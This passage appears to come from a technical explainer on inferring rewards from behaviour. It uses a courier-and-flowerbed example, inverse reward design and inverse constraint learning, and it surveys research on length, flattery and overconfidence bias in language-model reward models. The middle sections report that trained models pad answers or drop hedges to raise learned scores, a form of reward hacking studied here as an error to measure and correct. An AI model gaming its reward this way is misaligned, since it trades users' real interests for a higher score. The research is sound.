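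The robot still correctly replaced the battery and kept the train going, unlike robots that penalised every change to the room or every loss of options. But Alice did not dislike batteries, and a real person who had paid for them would presumably mind using them up. Given a dustbin, a robot with this reward might throw away the remaining batteries.

The method also provides little evidence about harms that nobody had a chance to cause. When the vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice, its inferred weight was close to zero and the robot broke it. Similarly, if nobody could afford to repair a damp wall, the damp is poor evidence that they don't mind it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same inference with a carpet that lies between people and their goal. An untrodden carpet suggests that they chose to go round it. A worn carpet is much weaker evidence that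 they didn't mind damaging it, since people who wanted to protect it may have been in a hurry.

### Long answers

Language models are an example already in use. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict these choices. The reward model usually relies on the two-option version of the noisily rational choice model. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well.

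Answers that make more useful points tend to be longer. Suppose raters value each useful point at 3 units and each hundred words of reading at $-1$. If every point in the training data takes a hundred words, the learner can determine only the sum, 2, and may assign 1 unit to each point and 1 to each hundred words. A hundred words of padding then raises the learned reward by 1 and lowers the raters' own by 1. Real reward models don't have just two weights, but usefulness and length also tend to increase together in real answers.

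Singhal, Goyal and colleagues did the early work on length bias in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which investigated the correlation between length and reward. Later researchers have treated it as one of several related biases. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

To find out whether raters liked length or tolerated it, an experimenter has to offer them the same content in fewer words. Raters who tolerated length for the sake of content should prefer the shorter version. With the weights above and $\beta = 1$, they would choose an answer a hundred words shorter 73% of the time. Raters who didn't care about length would split evenly, and raters who liked it would favor the longer one. This test is the language-model equivalent of opening a gate that makes both routes take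 4 minutes.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For 100 questions, they had a language model rewrite an answer to be more verbose, then rewrite it back, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each pair. The researchers did the same for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models they tested chose the verbose version about 60% of the time. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at $+0.36$ with a reward model's choice and at $-0.12$ with people's choices.

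This is the expected result if people had tolerated these features and the reward model had learned to reward them. But the average includes jargon and vagueness, so it is only indirect evidence about length. Rewriting an answer can also change its content. In one example, the longer answer about exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day. Someone who prefers that answer may want the extra advice, though anyone who still prefers the shorter one probably dislikes the extra words.

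Their correction adds training pairs that mark the exaggerated version as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. But the added pairs don't come from raters. They build in the assumption that more of each feature is worse, which would be wrong for raters who liked the feature or didn't care about it.

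Correcting a reward model that has learned to value length can make it penalize length too heavily. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can grow longer and stay correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 and a verbose correct one of about 477. A model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. An older model did no better than chance with the concise answer but usually chose the verbose one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was verbose.

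Fein and colleagues correct both errors by editing the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers $h$. They average these numbers over verbose answers and over concise ones, take the difference as the direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) that represents verbosity, and remove it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

For the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the direction didn't work for flattery, because the models seem to represent agreeing with a mistaken user in much the same way as agreeing with a correct one.

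Other corrections subtract from the score. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, subtracts both a penalty proportional to length and a learned estimate of how much of the score comes from wordy style. A fixed penalty per word applies equally to padding and to steps the proof needs, so its size has to match how much readers mind length.

### Four checks on a learned reward

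The checks below run from the cheapest to the most demanding. A reward can pass the early ones and fail later.

#### Read the sign of each weight

An engineer who sees $+3$ for trampling flowers in the list of weights should immediately be suspicious. A neural network has no such list, but the engineer can measure how its score changes when each input increases slightly. Tien and colleagues did this at every moment of a movement and found that the score rewarded effort and speed.

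This check misses errors in the size of a weight. A weight of $-0.5$ has the right sign for a courier whose true weight is $-4$, but a robot with that weight would cross a bed to save one minute. In a network, the sign can also vary from state to state. The feeding robot's reward correctly rose as the spoon approached the mouth from the front. It should have started to fall once the spoon passed behind the head, where the recorded movements seldom went, but it kept rising.

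The check can also give false alarms. In the muddy garden, the shaped reward was positive for flattening flowers, although the courier didn't value that for its own sake. An engineer also needs some idea of which sign is right, and for a feature like length, that may be what is in doubt.

#### Vary one effect and hold the goal fixed

The next step is to score the same 4-minute delivery twice, once with a trampled bed and once without. The learned reward is 2 with the damage and $-1$ without it, so the damage raises the score. The courier's own reward is 2 with the damage and 6 without it. Fein and colleagues apply this check to length, using verbose and concise answers.

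A controlled test is more reliable than looking for a correlation. One of the newer models that penalised verbosity in the controlled test still had a positive correlation of 0.27 between length and reward on the wider benchmark, presumably because better answers there tended to be longer.

The check requires changing one effect alone, but rewriting an answer often changes several. The edited case may also be unlike anything in the training data. No recorded delivery through that garden left the flowers standing, so a neural network's score for one that did could be close to arbitrary.

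Averages can also hide a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the result. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the *same* instruction, all four of the newer reward models had a negative correlation after the correction, and in three of them it was stronger than before. The second comparison matters more because a language model in training has to choose among answers to the same instruction.

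#### Remove the goal

An agent that merely tolerates an effect in order to reach a goal should not pursue that effect when the goal is unavailable. One can test this by removing the goal and watching what the trained robot does, as on the day with no parcel, when only the vandal went out. In Chen and colleagues' grid, one could block the way to the goal and see whether the agent settles for still water. For a language model, one could ask questions that one word answers completely and see whether the model pads its answers.

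A robot can pass this check and still have learned a weight with the wrong sign. With a weight of $+0.5$, it wouldn't walk 3 minutes to trample a bed, but it would choose the bed over a path that took just as long. The check also can't distinguish a robot that has learned to ignore the cost (a weight of zero) from one that has learned to avoid it (a weight of $-4$), since both stay at home.

The learned reward function might reward trampling only while the robot is carrying a parcel, in which case removing the parcel would stop the trampling without showing the fault. A robot that has never been without a parcel may also behave oddly just because the situation is new. Scoring the possible outcomes with the learned reward function, as well as watching the robot, helps to distinguish a bad reward function from a robot's failure to handle a new situation.

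#### Inspect optimised behaviour

The remaining check is to train a program on the learned reward and evaluate its behavior using people's judgments or another measure independent of that reward. Anyone who watched the arm would have seen it spinning.

Measuring prediction error isn't enough to show whether a tolerated cost has been learned as a value, even when the test compares the learned reward directly with the true one. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers on the kinds of movement in the training data (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the situations that the optimised robots reached (0.164 against 0.130).

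Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result about corrections to a reward model. In the usual training method, the optimised model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x, y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the language model before training, $R$ is the reward and $\tau$ controls how closely training keeps to that starting model. A fixed set of test answers contains no information about $\pi_{\text{start}}$. The proof constructs four starting models for which every score on the test set is identical, even scores that use the true reward. After training, one has improved, and another has improved while picking up a different bias. A third has swapped one bias for another, and the last has become worse because the correction went too far.

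They also trained a small language model with a penalty on length to see whether this happens in practice. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

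One likely reason is that hedging takes words. Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge, so a model under pressure to be brief can raise its score in two ways by dropping the hedge. An engineer who measured only length would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out a similar swap of one bias for another. They recommend training from at least two different starting models and measuring at least confidence and flattery along with length.

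A program can behave badly even when its learned reward is good. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a simulated running robot, the badly trained program scored 191 under the learned reward and the good one scored 816. The reward had ranked them correctly, but the training had failed to find the better behaviour. Comparing the two scores is a quick way to tell whether the problem lies in the reward or the training.

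Inspection also covers only the effects somebody measures and the places where the program runs. The courier's robot's mistake can appear only where there is a path that avoids the flowers or a flowerbed the robot has no need to cross. It is better to run this test in a simulator, which avoids damaging real flowers.

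## Acting when an effect cannot be classified

A robot may have to act before the learner is sure. After ten crossings in the original garden and two walks along the shortened path, the learner assigned probability 0.71 to the courier disliking trampling ($w = -1$) and 0.29 to his liking it ($w = +1$). The robot that takes over his round must deliver parcels that morning despite this uncertainty.

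### When the ambiguity does no harm

Suppose crossing the bed at some house saves $s$ minutes. A robot with $w = -1$ should cross if $s$ is more than 1. A robot with $w = +1$ should cross as long as crossing loses less than a minute. The best route therefore depends on the weight only when $s$ is between $-1$ and 1. In the original garden, crossing saves 3 minutes, so the robot can cross without knowing which weight is right.

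Skalse and colleagues state the general condition using two functions of the reward. $f(R)$ is the data that a person with reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ is whatever the robot needs to work out, such as the best route. Ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Skalse and Abate checked this condition for the standard models of a demonstrator, assuming that the robot works in the environment where the learner watched him. If the demonstrator is noisily rational, all the rewards that fit his behaviour rank every policy in the same order. If he is an exact maximiser, those rewards agree about the best policies but usually not about the rest. That can matter when the robot can't do what he did. Suppose it is too heavy to cross the bed and must choose between the 7-minute path and a 6-minute way through the roses next door.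 The courier's crossings don't show which he would have preferred.

The guarantee no longer holds in a new environment. If actions have even slightly different consequences there, or the robot discounts rewards at a different rate from the demonstrator, some of the reward functions that fit the demonstrations can rank policies in opposite orders. A short list of known features rules out most of these cases, but it doesn't determine the sign of $w$.

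Lazzati and Metelli object that a yes-or-no condition is hard to check and doesn't show how much a wrong reward would matter. They give each use of the reward a loss $L(r, x)$, the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The robot then makes the choice that achieves

$$\min_{x} \; \max_{r \,\in\, \text{feasible set}} L(r, x).$$

The uninformativeness of the data for a given use is the smallest achievable worst-case loss. If it is too large, someone has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

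In one example, a simulated person called Alice likes passing certain objects on a road, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference ranges from $-0.62$ to 1.02 among the rewards that still fit. The learner outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. If it had picked one of those rewards arbitrarily, its estimate could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the learner still can't determine which way of steering Alice prefers.

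### Four ways to choose a route

At the next house the path takes 4.6 minutes and crossing the bed takes 4. Crossing saves 0.6 minutes, so the sign of $w$ now matters. We can score each choice relative to taking the path, using 0.713 for the probability of dislike to avoid rounding errors.

| Policy | What the robot does | If $w = -1$ | If $w = +1$ | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the average reward | Crosses | $-0.4$ | $+1.6$ | $+0.17$ |
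| Act on the worst plausible reward | Takes the path | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Treat trampling as forbidden | Takes the path | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Ask, and get a free and reliable answer | Does what the courier prefers | $0$ | $+1.6$ | $+0.46$ |

**The average** favours the bed, although the courier probably dislikes trampling it:

$$0.713 \times (-0.4) + 0.287 \times 1.6 \approx 0.17.$$

The robot loses little if he dislikes the damage and gains a lot if he likes it. It would switch to the path if the probability that he dislikes the damage rose above 0.8, and one more morning on which he chose the path when both routes took the same time would raise it above that level.

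Much of the gain comes from the possibility that the courier enjoys ruining flowers. An engineer might refuse to have a robot serve that wish and treat any positive weight on damage as zero. Crossing would then score $0.713 \times (-0.4) + 0.287 \times 0.6 \approx -0.11$, and the robot would take the path. This is a moral decision by the engineer rather than an inference about the courier. If the engineer applied the same rule to every side effect, the robot would also ignore harmless pleasures, such as the exercise the courier gets on the walk.

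**The worst case** can favour either route, depending on how it is defined. If it means the lowest possible score, the robot should take the path, since crossing might score $-0.4$. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, the loss from choosing a route is how far it falls short of the best one. Crossing falls short by at most 0.4, if the courier dislikes trampling, while the path falls short by 1.6 if he likes it. A robot that minimises its largest shortfall therefore crosses the bed. If it can choose at random, crossing on 80% of mornings reduces the largest expected shortfall to 0.32. Neither version uses the probabilities, so a 1% chance that he likes trampling would lead to the same choice as a 29% chance.

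A constraint against crossing the bed gives the same route here as planning for the worst plausible reward, but only because crossing saves little time. In the original garden, crossing saves 3 minutes, so it scores at least 2 more than the path even if the courier minds the robot doing so. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward therefore crosses, while a constrained robot walks round. Where the only way in crosses the bed, the constrained robot doesn't deliver the parcel.

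**Asking** has a value that the robot can calculate in advance. With a reliable answer it would score 0.46 on average instead of 0.17, a gain of about 0.29 minutes, or 17 seconds, which is hardly enough to justify a telephone call about one parcel. Over a hundred deliveries to houses like this one, the same answer would save 29 minutes. A robot that would otherwise take the path gains more from the answer, the full 0.46 minutes per delivery.

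Less reliable answers can be worthless. Suppose, as before, that a courier who dislikes trampling says he would take the path 90% of the time, and one who likes it says so 70% of the time. If he says "the path", the probability that he dislikes trampling rises to 0.76, which is still below 0.8, so the robot crosses. It also crosses if he says he would cross, so the question isn't worth asking for this decision. Watching him choose once more between two 4-minute routes could change the robot's route, and is worth about 0.09 minutes per delivery for that reason.

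### Inverse reward design

The same problem arises when an engineer writes the reward by hand, since she can only weigh the effects she has thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and chooses weights that work well there. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

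Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights she wrote and $\theta$ the weights she really has. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour, by her own standards, on the training maps:

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(\xi) \mid \xi \text{ results from } \tilde\theta \text{ in training}\big]\Big).$$

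No training map contains lava, so weights of $-10$ and $+10$ on lava would produce the same behaviour on those maps. The robot is therefore as unsure about lava after seeing the designer's reward as it was before. It becomes fairly sure about the weight on grass, because different weights would have produced different routes.

The robot can be uncertain about lava and still cross it. If it thinks that weights of $-10$, 0 and $+10$ are equally likely, their average is zero, and it will cross lava to save a single step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a set of weights from its beliefs and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. They tried finding the worst weights for the route as a whole and finding them separately at each step.

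Suppose the robot knows that the courier likes trampling either tulips or roses ($+1$) and dislikes trampling the other ($-1$), but not which is which. A shortcut over both beds saves 0.6 minutes. If the robot evaluates the route as a whole, the flowers cancel out under either set of weights, so the shortcut scores $+0.6$. If it evaluates each step separately, it assumes that he dislikes tulips while it is among the tulips and dislikes roses while it is among the roses, so it scores the shortcut at $-1.4$ and goes round. Planning step by step is too pessimistic, because no courier the robot considers possible dislikes both. It still worked better in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot samples only a limited number of sets of weights. Planning step by step, it needs one set that penalises lava, whereas planning for the whole route, it needs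 a single set that is right about every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot scores everything relative to the path, as in the table, the path always scores zero, and the robot takes it unless crossing is better under every plausible weight. If it scores everything relative to crossing, the path might score $-1.6$, and the robot crosses. An engineer who wants the robot to be careful therefore has to choose the careful option as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. Using the starting position makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average features from training makes it try to reproduce what it did in training. This worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

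The tests simulated grids in which 5% of the squares were lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, and the cautious robot did so much less. In a second task, two sensors always gave matching readings in training, but only one of them read lava as the target. The cautious robot usually went to a target that both sensors identified. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no feature for lava. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had already labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. All the rewards were weighted sums of features, and the designer was simulated.

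The method also applies to demonstrations, because one of its approximations is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The robot works out how it would have behaved in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as $\beta$ demonstrations by a person, and infers the weights from them.

### Inverse constraint learning

Some of the things people avoid are better described as forbidden than as penalties to be weighed against other goals. A driver doesn't hit a pedestrian to save a few minutes, for example. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer what the demonstrator may not do. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these methods generally assume that the learner already knows the reward, because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour.

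Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the noisily rational choice model and remove the forbidden trajectories from the options. For a set of forbidden actions $C$, an allowed trajectory has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi')}},$$

and a forbidden one has probability zero. Forbidding something makes everything that remains more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most tempting options without removing anything the demonstrator did.

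Suppose the learner observes the courier with $w = -2$ but knows only that he loses 1 unit per minute. At the second house he takes the 5-minute path, although crossing the flowerbed takes 4 minutes. The model gives this choice a probability of 27% without a constraint and 100% with the rule "never tread on a flowerbed". Five such trips are about 700 times as probable under the rule as without it, so the learner adopts the rule.

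Then he crosses the bed in the original garden to save three minutes. The rule now gives his record a probability of zero, so the learner has to drop the rule. Since the known reward contains nothing about flowers, the learner can no longer represent his dislike of trampling them. It could forbid crossing the bed at the second house and allow it in the original garden, which would fit every trip but wouldn't help the robot at a third house.

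This is why we can learn so little about the bad effects people accept from a rule inferred from what they avoid. The accepted effects appear in the demonstrations, and the rule allows anything that appears there. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a single violation prevents their method from learning a constraint, and hope to relax this requirement so that it can learn rules that people usually follow. A rule with exceptions would be closer to the courier's attitude, but predicting the exceptions would require knowing how many minutes he would give up to spare a flowerbed, which is the weight the learner was originally meant to infer.

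Where people do follow a rule, the method can work well. On a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, it recovered most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way even without the ban. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor, the method found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

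Inferring false rules is a general risk, because forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated always fits the data best. Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the size of the constraint set, which has a similar effect.

Later methods use neural networks to represent more complicated constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a classifier to separate the states an expert visits from those a reward-seeking program visits. In the original garden, the courier and a program that only saves time both cross the bed, so a classifier would find no difference there.

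*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that generates the tempting alternatives artificially. It slightly alters an expert's actions, predicts the results with a learned model of the environment, and keeps the altered versions that would have earned more reward. If the expert did as well as the rules allowed, each of these must break a rule somewhere. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one. On one of them, a four-legged "ant", violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand, while reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

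When an agent passes up an action that would have earned more, we can't conclude that the action is forbidden if the known reward leaves out something the agent wants to avoid. Nobody forbids the courier to cross at the second house. Crossing would have earned him more if only time counted, but he passed it up because he minds the damage. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward as a limitation of their method.

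### What caution costs

A robot that avoids whatever might be bad also avoids things that might be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava. The less the robot knows, the more good options it passes up. If it has seen only one crossing, by a courier who always takes the better option, $w$ could be as low as $-3$, and a robot that assumes the worst case will refuse any shortcut that saves less than three minutes.

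The average already accounts for serious harms if the probabilities are right, since a 5% chance of losing 100 units lowers it by 5. But the figure of 0.71 depends on assuming $\beta = 1$. If the learner had assumed $\beta = 5$, the same twelve mornings would have put the probability of dislike above 0.999, and the average would have favoured the path. Caution is more reasonable when the robot has little reason to trust its probabilities and the possible harm is hard to undo. With only 0.6 minutes and a bed of annuals at stake, an engineer could reasonably choose either route.

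Caution can also make a robot copy the demonstrator's habits, including the bad ones. In the earlier example, a hedge hides a 3-minute path, so the courier takes a 4-minute route across the flower bed without knowing he could avoid it. Inverse constraint learning would infer from his crossings a rule against using the path, and the robot would trample the flowers to obey it.

Worst-case planning has the same effect when a side effect has always come with the goal. Suppose the robot learned from either the dutiful courier or the vandal in the garden with only one way in, and now delivers to the garden that also has a clean 7-minute path. Crossing the bed scores 2 for both men, while the path scores 3 for the dutiful courier and $-5$ for the vandal. The worst-case robot therefore crosses the bed in case its demonstrator wanted the flowers trampled. Minimising the largest possible shortfall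 from the best score leads to the same choice, since crossing falls short by at most 1 and the path by as much as 7. Lazzati and Metelli note that many imitation-learning algorithms can be seen as applications of their robust approach, and here the robust choice is to imitate the demonstrator.

Both men fit the record equally well, so better planning can't fix this. The robot needs either an assumption about how common vandals are or some new evidence. If it acts on the average score, it takes the path when it puts the chance that the courier was a vandal below one in eight. At 5%, the path scores 2.6 on average and the bed scores 2. A reliable answer from the courier would raise the average to 2.95, so asking him is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.35 minutes.
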